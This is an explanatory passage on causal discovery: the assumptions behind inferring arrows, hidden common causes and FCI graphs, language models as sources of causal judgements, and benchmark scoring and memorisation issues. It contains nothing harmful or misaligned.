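### How another variable can settle the direction

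Verma and Pearl also give a procedure for making such a drawing from data. It first links every pair of variables that stays associated no matter which other variables are held fixed, then puts arrowheads at the colliders. If pointing a remaining line one way would create a new collider or a loop, the procedure points it the other way.

Suppose the care-home records also cover inner-ear disease, which causes dizziness and has nothing to do with who takes the pill. The pill and ear disease are independent overall but associated among dizzy residents, so the recipe gives

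pill → dizziness ← ear disease

The arrow between dizziness and falls must now point to falls. If it pointed the other way, dizziness would be a collider between the pill and falls, and the data show no such collider. Adding one column has fixed the direction of every arrow without an experiment. Anyone who wants data to be able to contradict pill → dizziness → falls should therefore record other causes of dizziness. The arrows into dizziness could still reflect a hidden common cause.

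### The assumptions behind the arrows

This rests on assumptions that we cannot fully test with the data. One is the Markov condition, which holds that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us more information about it. The basic recipe also assumes that there are no hidden common causes.

Critics of the Markov condition have proposed counterexamples, and Spirtes and colleagues reply to most of them by pointing to a missing variable. In one counterexample, pressing a television's unreliable switch tends to turn on both sound and picture or neither, so the switch doesn't account for the association between them. Spirtes and colleagues reply that the graph omits whether the circuit closed. Some experiments in quantum physics are hard to explain this way, but they have little bearing on care homes. A sceptic could still object that a missing variable can excuse any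 failure of the condition. In practice, an auditor can't test the Markov condition separately from the claim that the list of variables is complete.

The remaining assumption is that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph. The technical literature calls this "faithfulness", which is unrelated to whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose, for example, that A influences C directly, so that they match 82% of the time, and that both influence B. When A and C disagree, B is equally likely to match either one. When they agree, B matches them 81 times in 82. This graph has an additional arrow and reproduces the A, B, C table perfectly, but the assumption excludes it because A and C are independent given B only by numerical coincidence. If B matched them 80 times in 82 instead, A and C would no longer be independent given B.

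Spirtes and colleagues argue that such coincidences are too delicate to worry about. They prove that in linear systems the arrow strengths that produce them have measure zero, so strengths picked at random would have no chance of producing one. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) reports the same result for networks of yes-or-no variables, but warns that the assumption often fails when some variables are exact functions of others. If B always matched A and C always matched B, knowing any one of them would tell you the other two. Every pair would then be independent given the third, and Verma and Pearl's recipe would draw no links. Near-coincidences are a problem too. If the pill causes some falls through dizziness and prevents almost as many by keeping people in bed, data from a few hundred residents may not show any association between the pill and falls.

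An invented example by the statistician E. H. Simpson, which Spirtes and colleagues analyse, shows how badly this can go. Among men, 62% of treated patients survive, compared with 57% of untreated ones. Among women, the figures are 44% and 40%. Yet because more of the women get the treatment and women survive less often, overall survival is 50% with or without it. Treatment and survival are independent overall but associated within each sex, which is the signature of a collider. If there are no accidental independences, the only graph that fits is

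treatment → sex ← survival

in which being treated and staying alive determine whether a patient is a man or a woman. Spirtes and colleagues say that they would of course prefer the ordinary graph, given what the variables mean. The knowledge that rules out the absurd one is not in the table.

### What else can orient an arrow

Time order is the least controversial way to narrow the choice of graphs. If A happens before B and B before C, only A → B → C remains of the original three. Judea Pearl proved a general version in 1988, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out. It assumes that the order of the variables is known, there are no hidden common causes, the Markov condition holds, every combination of values has a non-zero probability and no arrow is superfluous. Only one DAG then fits the probabilities, even without the assumption about accidental independences. The difficulty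 is getting the order. A care home will record when a resident fell but probably not when she started to feel dizzy. Time order can also contradict the arrows inferred from the data. Verma and Pearl consider a case where the data imply an arrow from a to b but b happened first, and suggest that a hidden common cause may explain the conflict.

Assumptions about the form of each relationship can also single out one graph. *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) introduces LiNGAM, which recovers the whole graph from continuous measurements if its assumptions hold, including that there are no hidden common causes. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) shows that a graph is also identifiable, under mild conditions, if each effect equals some function of its causes plus independent random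 noise.

*Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2009) extends the method to variables with only a few values. Suppose A is yes in 30% of cases and B copies it with 10% errors. Predicting B from A gives an error rate of 10% whichever value A has. Predicting A from B gives an error rate of 21% when B is yes and 5% when B is no. The method infers A → B because the error rate is constant in that direction. It can't infer a direction in the original example, because yes and no are evenly split and the error rate is 10% in both directions.

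Such an arrow can be trusted only as far as the assumption that errors occur at a constant rate. A process that ran from B to A with error rates of 21% and 5% would produce exactly the same table, and the method would get the direction wrong. Unequal error rates are not unusual. Medical tests, for example, often have different false negative and false positive rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when variables have a limited set of values and no assumption is made about the form of their relationships, the data can narrow the possible graphs only to an equivalence class.

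An experiment needs no such assumption. If someone sets B to yes in every case, leaving everything else alone, the four graphs make different predictions:

| Graph | A is yes | C is yes |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 50% | 90% |
| A ← B ← C | 90% | 50% |
| A ← B → C | 90% | 90% |
| A → B ← C | 50% | 50% |

The target of an experiment determines which graphs it can distinguish. Setting A by hand would change B and C under the first graph but neither under the second and third, so those two would remain indistinguishable. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) adds the experiment to the graph as another variable, with an arrow into whatever it targets, and Verma and Pearl's test then applies to the enlarged graph. An experiment on B forms a new collider with A in the first graph, with C in the second and with neither in the third, so the three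 graphs are no longer equivalent.

### The language model as a witness

When there is no time order and nobody can run an experiment, researchers have traditionally asked an expert. In the theory, a language model's judgement counts as testimony, just as the expert's does.

Language models can be good at judging the direction of a causal link. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2026) compared statistical algorithms with three inexpensive language models on 26 published networks. Given 10,000 rows of simulated data, the algorithms found 80% of the true links, compared with 60% for the models. But the models got the direction right for 96% of the true links they found, and the algorithms for only 77% of theirs. Only 7% of the models' false arrows were true arrows reversed, while 31% were direct arrows for effects that run through another variable. The 96% may overstate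 the models' ability. The researchers disguised the variable names to stop the models from reproducing memorised networks, but they had another model write the disguises and descriptions after giving it the correct network, and they acknowledge that these may contain causal hints.

A model can pick one graph from an equivalence class, and it may pick the right one, but the data can't confirm the choice because every graph in the class fits them equally well. If the model picks A ← B → C and the truth is A → B → C, no number of further observations of A, B and C will reveal the mistake.

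This limits even careful ways of combining the two sources. The system in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* asks a model the same question five times and keeps only the directions that appear in all five answers. The model can set the direction of a link but not add one, and strong statistical evidence can overrule it. But that evidence can overrule only a direction that would take the graph out of its class, for example if the model pointed both A and C at B. It can't overrule a choice within the class, which is where the model's help is needed.

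Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, want to exclude such testimony altogether. They argue that language models predict each word from all the words before it, while a causal graph relates each variable only to its direct causes. This argument is weak, because people also produce sentences one word at a time, and the order of the words doesn't limit what they can report. Their argument about scoring is better. Some algorithms score each candidate graph on how well it fits the data, then add a bonus for agreeing with the language model. Wu and colleagues object that the two numbers are on different scales, so either may outweigh the other. The problem is worse within an equivalence class, where a standard fit score is the same for every graph, so even a tiny bonus determines which graph is chosen.

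One proposal is to let a model guide the search for a graph and use the data to choose the final graph. But the data can't distinguish between graphs in the same equivalence class, so a search that starts from the model's suggestion may keep the model's arrows unless it reports the whole class. Excluding testimony from people or models also discards useful information. In Simpson's example, almost any person or model could have supplied the fact that a treatment doesn't determine a patient's sex.

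Human experts need the same scrutiny. In *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) imagine a lung specialist who is right about smoking and symptoms but can say nothing about travel history, and a generalist who has an opinion on every link and is wrong about some of them. When they asked 20 people about the links in a small network of respiratory disease, confidence varied widely between people and between questions. They criticise the common practice of turning such opinions into hard constraints because it hides uncertainty and disagreement.

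### Marking what each arrow rests on

An auditable graph should show whether each link comes from data or from a language model's output, and show the same separately for the link's direction. In A — B — C, both links come from the data. If the model's output adds that A causes B, the other arrow must run from B to C, because an arrow from C to B would make B a collider, which the data rule out. The second arrow looks like a statistical result, but it depends on the model's claim about the first. A reviewer who rejects that claim should see both arrowheads disappear.

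*GENESIS* (Thorat, Kolla and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this idea. It describes a system that records a justification for every arrow in its final graph: statistical evidence, a "Markov blanket" check or the verdict of a language model acting as judge. The paper reports that every arrow is traceable, though the system guarantees this by design. The breakdown by type of justification is more informative. In a network about lung cancer, the system attributed one of the four arrows to statistics and three to the blanket check. In two of the other four networks, it attributed every arrow to the blanket check.

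That check tests whether each variable belongs to the other's immediate neighbourhood, according to both the data and a language model. Being neighbours is mutual, so the check would pass "cancer causes smoking" as readily as "smoking causes cancer". The direction comes from an earlier stage, in which a language model proposes three-variable graphs and the system scores them with a mixture of the model's confidence and several statistical measures. The label on the arrow from smoking to cancer accurately states why the system kept the link, but it gives a reviewer no reason to believe its direction. The formal definition of traceability also covers only the arrows that are present, although a missing arrow is a causal claim too.

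Kitson and Constantinou instead blend the sources into a single set of probabilities for each link. Suppose the statistical algorithms are split evenly over the direction of an arrow and the language models all point it forwards. The average is 75% forwards. An arrow that each source puts at 75% forwards gets the same number, even though the data favour a direction only in the second case. Blending does make the graphs more accurate, and the combined graph beat the better of the two sources in 22 of the 26 networks. A system could use the blend to draw the graph and keep the separate figures for the reviewer.

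For graphs drawn from text, *CSQL* (2026) describes a database that, like PROMETHEUS, links each causal claim to its source documents. A reviewer can trace any arrow back to the documents that assert it, but will find no other support for it there.

Marking an arrow "data" doesn't guarantee that it is correct either. Verma and Pearl point out that the sample needed for a reliable independence test grows exponentially with the number of variables held fixed. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* uses a simulated example about education, race, occupation and income to show how one wrong test result can make a standard algorithm infer the wrong directions. The paper's own system detected that the wrong result was inconsistent with the others, discarded it and recovered the true graph. A useful record would therefore include the test behind each arrow and any evidence that the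 system discarded.

### Reasoning graphs allow experiments

A reasoning graph is easier to test than a world graph because its subject is a computer program. A researcher can run a language model on the same patient's description with and without dizziness, whereas nobody can both give a resident the pill and withhold it on the same night. Because the researcher chose the wording, whatever normally puts dizziness into a description can't explain a difference between the two outputs. This removes much of the ambiguity about direction found in world graphs.

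Observing the model would be a poor substitute for intervening on it. Parts of a program are often exact functions of other parts, and in such cases the assumption of no accidental independences tends to fail. Time order also gives limited help. A chain of thought appears before the answer, so the printed answer can't have caused it, but the model's internal computation may have fixed the answer before the first word of reasoning appeared. That computation would then be a hidden common cause of both the reasoning and the answer.

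Experiments don't determine which variables to use, and different choices can produce rival explanations of the same network. Spirtes and colleagues describe a cue ball that may hit either or both of two other balls. If the graph records only that a collision occurred, what happens to one ball remains associated with what happens to the other, because the variable is too coarse to capture how the cue ball struck them. "The description mentions dizziness" is similarly coarse, since it covers both a resident who feels a little light-headed and one who can't stand unaided. A researcher who adds dizziness to a description has to choose a wording, and the effect on the verdict may depend on that choice.

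An edit may also change more than its target. Spirtes and colleagues predict how a smoking ban would affect cancer, assuming that everyone obeys and that the ban doesn't change how much people drink. They stress that this assumption must come from outside the measurements. Edits to text need a similar assumption. If a researcher deletes the word "dizzy" but leaves a sentence about the resident clutching the furniture, the model may infer dizziness anyway. Writing "no dizziness" instead may suggest that a doctor had some reason to check for it. If the edited description is unlike anything a doctor would write, the model's response may reflect how it handles strange text more than how it handles patients.

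## Hidden common causes

In the fork A ← B → C from the coin-toss example, B causes both A and C. If the column for B is deleted, A and C still match in 82% of cases. A DAG with only these two variables needs an arrow between them, because without one it would imply that they match half the time. But an arrow in either direction would be false. For example, A → C predicts that if someone sets A to yes in every case, C will be yes in 82% of them, but C would stay at 50% because it depends on B, not A. If A is the sleeping pill, C is falls and B is unrecorded insomnia, a care home that trusted this graph would withdraw the pill to prevent falls that it doesn't cause.

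### Graphs that leave room for a missing variable

The FCI algorithm, which COAT uses, is the standard way to represent this possibility. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), FCI drops the assumption that there are no hidden common causes but keeps the Markov condition and the assumption of no accidental independences. Like PC, it links every pair of variables and deletes the links that the independences rule out, but it puts a circle, meaning "unknown", at each end of every link. It then replaces circles with arrowheads at colliders and applies further rules to resolve as many of the remaining circles as it can.

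The result is a partial ancestral graph, or PAG. Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues (2011), in *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables*, set out what the marks mean. An arrowhead at a variable means that it does not cause the variable at the other end. A plain end, or tail, means that it does. If we ignore selection effects, which arise when the way cases get into the records creates associations, a reviewer can read the edges as follows:

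| Edge | What a reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|
| A → C | A causes C, directly or through other variables, and C does not cause A. |
| A ↔ C | Neither causes the other. A hidden variable causes both. |
| A o→ C | C does not cause A. A may cause C, a hidden variable may cause both, or both may be true. |
| A o–o C | A and C are associated, but the data don't show why. |
| no edge | Neither directly causes the other, and no hidden variable directly causes both. |

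Even a plain arrow from A to C does not rule out a hidden common cause. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains that a graph of this type allows only one edge per pair, so the same arrow is used when A causes C and the two also share a hidden cause.

With only A and C on record, FCI returns A o–o C. This is correct but not very informative. More columns can help. In the earlier example with ear disease, FCI would draw

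pill o→ dizziness ←o ear disease

because something unrecorded, such as anxiety, might lead people to take the pill and also make them dizzy. But it would still draw a plain arrow from dizziness to falls, and here the data also rule out a hidden common cause of those two. If there were one, dizziness would be a collider between the pill and that hidden cause, so the pill and falls would be associated among dizzy residents. The records in that example show no such association. The conclusion covers every possible hidden cause of both, including those that nobody has thought of.

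Other records could show that a hidden cause must exist. Suppose that dizzy residents fall more often than the rest, but pill-takers are dizzier than other residents without falling more, and residents with slippery floors fall more without being dizzier. If dizziness caused falls, pill-takers would fall more, and if falls caused dizziness, residents with slippery floors would be dizzier. FCI therefore draws dizziness ↔ falls, which means that something unrecorded, perhaps dehydration, must be causing both. Colombo and colleagues use a graph of this shape to show that sometimes no DAG over the recorded variables has the right independences.

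*Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) notes that FCI's full set of rules recovers all the marks that the independences can determine, if every independence test gives the right result. Resolving any remaining circle requires other evidence, which users can supply by requiring or forbidding particular marks. Some users now get those marks from a language model. As with the choice of a graph within an equivalence class, the same data can't show that the model chose wrongly.

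### More answers for the model to choose from

*Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (Verma, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compares two prompts for asking a model about each pair of variables. (This Verma is not Pearl's co-author.) The DAG prompt offers four answers: X causes Y, Y causes X, there is no causal relationship, or don't know. The PAG prompt adds three more: there may be a hidden common cause, the relationship is uncertain but one direction is ruled out, or the relationship is entirely uncertain.

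The researchers scored the resulting graphs by structural intervention distance, which counts the pairs of variables for which a graph would lead to the wrong conclusion about an intervention. On Asia, an eight-variable network about lung disease, the PAG prompt reduced the average from 6.4 to 3.8 with the model's randomness set to zero. At two higher settings, the average fell from 5.2 to 3.5 and from 5.4 to 4.0. On Earthquake, a five-variable network about a burglar alarm, the averages at the same three settings fell from 1.0 to 0, from 1.4 to 0 and from 1.6 to 0.8.

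Neither network contains a hidden common cause, so "there may be a hidden common cause" was never the right answer. The improvement suggests that the model draws fewer false arrows when it can choose other answers, but not that it can recognise hidden causes. Both networks are standard benchmarks that the model may have memorised, and PAG scoring is approximate.

The wording of the prompts is also a problem. The PAG prompt tells the model to choose "X o→ Y" when X is not a cause of Y, but the symbol means that Y is not a cause of X, so a model that followed the instructions would use the wrong mark. In the full system, which alternates between FCI and the language model, another prompt tells the model to think more about definite arrows and hidden common causes because "we need more of these options", so the number of hidden causes it reports will partly reflect that request.

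The combination still worked better than statistics alone on Asia. FCI recovered none of the definite arrows when given all 1,500 rows of data. The full system, which used the old GPT-3.5 and received the data in batches, recovered 60% of them, and 80% of the definite arrows it drew were correct.

### Naming the missing variable

A double-headed arrow doesn't identify the hidden cause, but language models are good at suggesting candidates. Verma and colleagues tested this on data about 1,599 red wines. Their system inferred a hidden common cause of density and quality, and the language model most often suggested alcohol content. They had left the alcohol column out of the data, so they could check the suggestion against real measurements. Another discovery algorithm, which they ran on the full data, inferred that alcohol influenced both. This is a proper outside test, but it covers a single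 case, and alcohol is an easy guess for wine.

In an earlier study, *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models*, Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2024) had models turn news about oil prices into causal graphs and guess which hidden variables affected the events. They collected 5,486 news events but had no correct graphs for comparison, so they checked a handful of documents by hand and asked the models to rate their own graphs. In an example about Malaysia's economy during the pandemic, two models gave the hidden factor different values but reached the same conclusion. Without correct graphs, the study could not determine which value was right or whether the factor existed. Gendron and colleagues acknowledge that the method can omit confounders.

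*Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) describes ProCI, a system in which a language model names a hidden variable and estimates its value for every person in the data. In the paper's example, the model suggests that economic status affects both whether patients have surgery and whether they recover. It then infers each patient's economic status partly from whether they had surgery and whether they recovered.

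Such values can create a false result. In an invented trial, 30 of the 100 residents who take a pill fall, compared with 20 of the 100 who don't. Suppose a model guesses that everyone who took the pill or fell has insomnia. Among these supposed insomniacs, 30 of the 100 who took the pill fell, compared with all 20 who didn't take it. Adjusting for the guessed insomnia therefore makes the pill appear to prevent falls, when it actually causes them. ProCI's guesses are less crude, but they also draw on the treatment and outcome columns.

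ProCI keeps adding variables until a statistical test finds no remaining sign of confounding. The test requires the outcome each person would have had under the other treatment, and the language model makes up those outcomes. The paper justifies this by arguing that a model's knowledge "potentially covers all relevant hidden confounders", which is close to assuming what the test is supposed to establish.

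ProCI's estimates have some outside evidence behind them. One of its datasets, on a job-training programme, includes a randomised control group, so the researchers could compare estimated effects with a trial. They combined five estimation methods with two language models. On people held out of the fitting, the error in the estimated effect fell in seven of the ten combinations and rose in three. With GPT-4o, one method's error fell from about 15 percentage points to 4, while another's rose from about 15 to 32. These results test the effect estimates but not the variables behind them. ProCI suggested childcare access and criminal records, for example, but nobody compared its values for either with real records. *VIGOR+* (2025) adds feedback from a statistical model to the same procedure, but that model also learns only from the recorded columns.

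In *Traceable Latent Variable Discovery Based on Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give language models a narrower role. A statistical algorithm places the hidden variables in the graph. Two language models then suggest what each variable represents, based on its neighbours, and a third combines their answers. The system then searches research papers, Wikipedia and medical databases for supporting evidence.

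On lung cancer screening data from a large hospital, the system identified 83% of the hidden variables correctly, compared with 43% for OpenAI's deep research tool. A suggestion counted as correct if five medical experts agreed with it, and nobody measured the suggested variables in patients. On two published social-science datasets, the system tied with the best competitor at 50% on one and led 58% to 56% on the other. The system had a large lead only where experts assessed the suggestions, which may be an easier test than matching a fixed answer key. The literature search is also an outside check, but a weak one, because the same models that made the suggestions judged whether the texts supported them. In the main cancer dataset, only 42% of the arrows to or from hidden variables had genuine supporting evidence.

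### When agreement has a common cause

Induced graphs also have hidden common causes. Let B be what most texts claim about some causal link, and let A and C be the answers of two models that each repeat the claim with one error in ten. As in the coin-toss table, the models agree 82% of the time, and their shared answer matches the texts in 810 of 820 cases. Their agreement is strong evidence of what the texts claim, but it adds nothing to the evidence that the claim is true. If a thousand websites copied a mistake about sleeping pills from one old textbook, both models would probably repeat it.

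Asking one model several times may not produce independent answers either. Verma and colleagues' system counts a model's repeated answers about each edge and treats an answer as background knowledge once it has enough votes. The system then adds that knowledge to later prompts, so later answers depend on earlier ones. On one dataset about visitors to an online shop, a measure of disagreement among the answers fell from 0.31 to zero over seven batches. The researchers interpret this as decreasing uncertainty, but only 26% of the definite arrows in the final graph were correct.

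Published support for a model's suggestion may not be independent evidence, because the model may have learned the suggestion from the same Wikipedia article that a search finds. A reviewer would do better to trace the claims back and count the separate datasets behind them, since ten answers that all rest on one study of 605 people provide no more evidence than that study.

In a reasoning graph, the question can be the common cause. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about sleeping pills, and in half of them the doctor mentions suspecting the drug. In that half, the model's reasoning mentions dizziness 90% of the time and its answer is yes 90% of the time. In the other half, both figures are 10%. If only the doctor's remark connects the two, reasoning that mentions dizziness is followed by a yes 82% of the time, and reasoning that doesn't is followed by a yes 18% of the time. Someone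 reading the transcripts might well draw an arrow from dizziness to the answer, even though deleting dizziness from the reasoning would not change the answer.

An auditor can see this common cause and hold it fixed by asking exactly the same question many times. If the mention of dizziness and the answer "yes" still go together, the wording of the question can't be the reason. But an early sentence in the reasoning, such as "sedatives are risky in old age", could lead to both. To rule that out, researchers have to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

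### No list is complete

The strongest reason to ask a model about hidden causes is that it may suggest one the researchers left out. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), four models each suggested three unmeasured confounders for four observational studies, and the paper describes all the suggestions as reasonable. For a study of smoking and lung scarring, every model suggested genetic susceptibility and workplace exposure to substances such as dust. For a study of environmental health, three models suggested diet, but one specified fish, another fruit and vegetables, and the third sodium and potassium.

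The paper cites earlier research to support the suggestions about dust and genes, so these were not new ideas. The original researchers may have known about them but lacked the data. A reviewer can still use such a list to look for records of workplace dust or ask why the study didn't adjust for it.

The list can't rule out other hidden causes. Each model gave three suggestions because the prompt specified three. Asking for thirty wouldn't help, because there is no limit on how many hidden variables a graph could have. Colombo and colleagues point out that this is why a single ancestral graph represents infinitely many DAGs. Human experts can't produce a complete list either. A randomised trial doesn't need one, because the coin flip that assigns treatment doesn't depend on insomnia, diet or anything else about the patient.

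Without a trial, a reviewer can still ask how strong a missing cause would have to be. One common measure, the E-value, is calculated from the risk ratio RR, the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

An association's E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden common cause would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the association away completely. If its risk ratio with one is smaller than that, its risk ratio with the other must be larger. The roughly threefold risk of injurious falls with benzodiazepines in the Shanghai study has an E-value of about 5.4. Insomnia's odds ratio of 1.52 in the Michigan nursing homes is far below that, so at that strength insomnia could not account for the Shanghai result alone. The 4% higher risk of emergency admission per medicine in the South London study has an E-value of about 1.24, and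 many unrecorded factors could be that strong.

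## Benchmark tests of causal discovery with language models

If researchers have the correct causal graph for a subject, they can count how many of a language model's arrows match it. Most of the evidence on the accuracy of world graphs comes from such tests. The results depend heavily on what the researchers count and on whether the correct graph was in the model's training data.

### How to score a graph

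Suppose the correct graph for the care home has four arrows: insomnia → pill, insomnia → falls, pill → dizziness and dizziness → falls. A model draws all four and adds a fifth, pill → falls. Its precision, the share of its arrows that are correct, is 4/5 or 80%. Its recall, the share of the correct arrows that it drew, is 100%. Many papers combine the two into an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect graph and 0.89 for this one:

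F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of arrows someone would have to add, delete or reverse to get the correct graph. The model's graph has one extra arrow, so its SHD is 1. A graph with only three of the correct arrows, missing insomnia → pill, also has an SHD of 1, but its error is more serious. An analyst using that graph would have no reason to adjust for insomnia and would blame the pill for falls that insomnia causes. With the model's graph and enough records, the analyst would still calculate the pill's effect correctly, because the data would show that the extra arrow carries no effect. Structural intervention distance (SID) counts the effects that a graph would lead an analyst to miscalculate, so it is zero for the model's graph and above zero for the graph with the missing arrow.

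A graph can have a good SID even if many of its arrows are false. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, Tench and Demeester (2026) had eight discovery algorithms vote on each link and used gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to settle disagreements. With 10,000 rows of data from Asia, the eight-variable network about lung disease, the combined graph had perfect recall and an SID of zero, but half of its arrows were false.

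SHD has a different weakness in that it can favour a graph with almost no arrows. In one test in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, a statistical method called NOTEARS-MLP found about 0.1% of the correct arrows in graphs with 15 variables, and its average SHD was 17.0. A language model working without data found 35% of the correct arrows but scored worse, at 18.8, because it also drew many false ones.

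### 97% accuracy and the "causal parrots" reply

Much of the early excitement came from a simpler test, in which a method must identify which of two causally linked variables is the cause. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kiciman, Ness and colleagues, 2023) reported 97% accuracy on this task with algorithms based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 13 points better than existing algorithms. Random guessing would get 50%. However, the statistical algorithms worked from columns of numbers, while the language models worked from the names of the variables. Names such as "altitude" and "temperature" can be enough to identify the cause without any data.

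*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) conjectures that language models succeed at causal questions by reciting causal statements from their training text. For example, a scientist can infer that altitude affects temperature by measuring both at many places, while a model can get the same causal arrow from a Wikipedia article that states it. The conjecture would also explain how models can answer causal questions at all, since observational data can't establish causal claims without causal assumptions. Text is a kind of observational data too, but it includes causal conclusions that people have already drawn.

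Recitation is an acceptable source for a world graph, just as a pharmacist can rely on someone else's research when looking up a side effect. Zečević and colleagues themselves define a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right answer about an intervention, wherever it learned that answer. But a reciting model will repeat errors in its sources, and it is of little use on a question that nobody has written about.

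### How often the training text states a link

OpenAI hasn't published the training text of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so outsiders can't check what it contains. Feng, Qu and colleagues avoided this problem in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (2024) by testing OLMo and BLOOM, two small models with public training text. They searched the text for sentences of the form "A causes B". OLMo's training text contains "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Across both models' training texts, correct causal statements were on average 12 times as common as incorrect ones.

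When Feng and colleagues grouped causal relations by how often they appeared, the models were generally more accurate on the common ones, but the strength of this pattern varied. The correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.85 in one test of OLMo but only 0.01 in one of BLOOM, although the rank correlation there was still fairly high (0.69). These correlations compare group averages, which usually makes a pattern look stronger than it is for individual relations. Frequent relations may also be easier for some other reason, such as being more obvious.

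A second experiment addressed that objection by controlling the frequency directly. Feng and colleagues invented 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", so OLMo could not have inferred any of them from general knowledge. They inserted each relation into ordinary documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. After further training on these documents, OLMo was more accurate on the relations that appeared more often. In another version, every correct relation appeared 1,000 times, and the researchers varied how many documents stated the reverse or denied the link. OLMo's answers affirmed the correct relation less often as the number of these contradictory statements increased.

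The published version of the study, *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2025), concludes that models have limited ability to generalise to new or rare causal relations. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) disagrees about the cause, attributing such failures to a lack of structured causal representation rather than too few training examples. The nonsense-word results show that exposure matters, but not that more exposure would be enough. Under either explanation, a model is likely to be most reliable on causal links that a reviewer could easily look up, and less reliable on rarer ones, such as an uncommon side effect of a new pill.

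### Familiar graphs and new ones

Researchers often test causal discovery on the same few public networks, including Asia, Cancer and Alarm, some of which date from the 1980s and 1990s. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) checked whether models such as GPT-4 had memorised these networks.

In one check, the prompt contained only a network's name, and the task was to list the network's variables. The F1 score was 1.00 for Cancer, Child and Alarm. Causal reasoning alone cannot derive Alarm's 37 variables from its name, so this is strong evidence of memorisation. The results were erratic, though. On Child, the score dropped to 0.11 when the prompt also supplied a quarter of the variables.

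In another check, the prompt gave the network's name and all its variables, and the model had to supply the arrows. It scored 1.00 on Asia, Cancer and Earthquake but 0.49 on Alarm. By itself, a perfect score here might come from general knowledge, since most people could guess that smoking causes lung cancer.

Srivastava and colleagues then collected four graphs from recent scientific papers, and both checks produced scores at or close to zero on them. The zeros for arrows are surprising, because a language model scored 0.56 on one of the graphs when the researchers asked about its variables using a standard method. The recall prompts seem to draw out memory more than causal judgement, which would make the perfect scores on the old networks more suspicious.

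The table shows F1 scores on the new graphs for the best purely statistical method, a language model without data, and the model combined with the PC algorithm.

| Graph | Variables | Best statistical method | Model only | PC and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, respiratory | 11 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
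| COVID-19, complications | 63 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Srivastava and colleagues contrast the model's score of 0.93 on Asia with about 0.55 on the Alzheimer's graph. Memorisation probably explains part of the gap, but the new graph is also harder. Five experts drew their own versions, which differed substantially, and the final graph kept any arrow that at least two of them had drawn. A model could therefore lose points for omitting an arrow that three of the five experts had also omitted. Although no method worked on the largest graph, the combination did best on every graph, so the model's knowledge was useful even when it hadn't memorised the correct graph.

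The newest models in these benchmark studies date from 2025, and many of the models tested are small. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better, but they were also trained on more text. One of the COVID-19 graphs appeared online in February 2022, too late to be in the training data of a model trained on text up to 2021 but not of one trained in 2026. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend building new benchmarks from each year's papers.

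### Whether there is a link at all

A language model may be good at identifying which of two linked variables is the cause but poor at judging whether two variables are linked. In Tench and Demeester's study, gpt-5-nano got the direction of a link right in 93% of answers, averaged over five networks, but was right about whether a link existed in only 66%. On Property, a network about property investment, its accuracy on existence was 44%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The existence questions were harder than average because the system used them only for links that half of the algorithms or fewer had found. The gap still matters for anyone who uses a model to draw a whole graph, since most pairs of variables in a typical graph have no direct link.

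Some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the reference graphs. Alarm, a patient-monitoring network, has no causal path between a kinked breathing tube and a pulmonary shunt, in which blood passes through the lungs without picking up oxygen. Tench and Demeester point out that a model could reasonably expect one, because a kinked tube affects ventilation. They left another network, Formed, out of this test because many of its arrows are diagnostic rather than causal. One arrow runs from violence to age, so a model that correctly denied that violence changes a person's age would be marked wrong.

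Many answer keys also leave out circumstances. Heavy rain causes flooding in a city with poor drainage, but light rain in a well-drained city doesn't. Feng and colleagues added short scenarios to questions about true causal relations. In one set, GPT-4o endorsed 69% of the relations without a scenario, 92% with a scenario that strengthened the link and 27% with one that weakened it. Adjusting answers to the scenario is sensible, but a benchmark with one fixed answer per pair can't score it as correct.

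People can't settle every case by common sense either. *ACCESS* (Vo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph of 725 everyday events, such as "a person needs money" and "a person gets a job". Vo and colleagues took candidate links from an existing dataset of annotated stories and had three people judge each one. The judges rejected about 60% of the links. Language models still struggled to identify causal pairs in the resulting graph.

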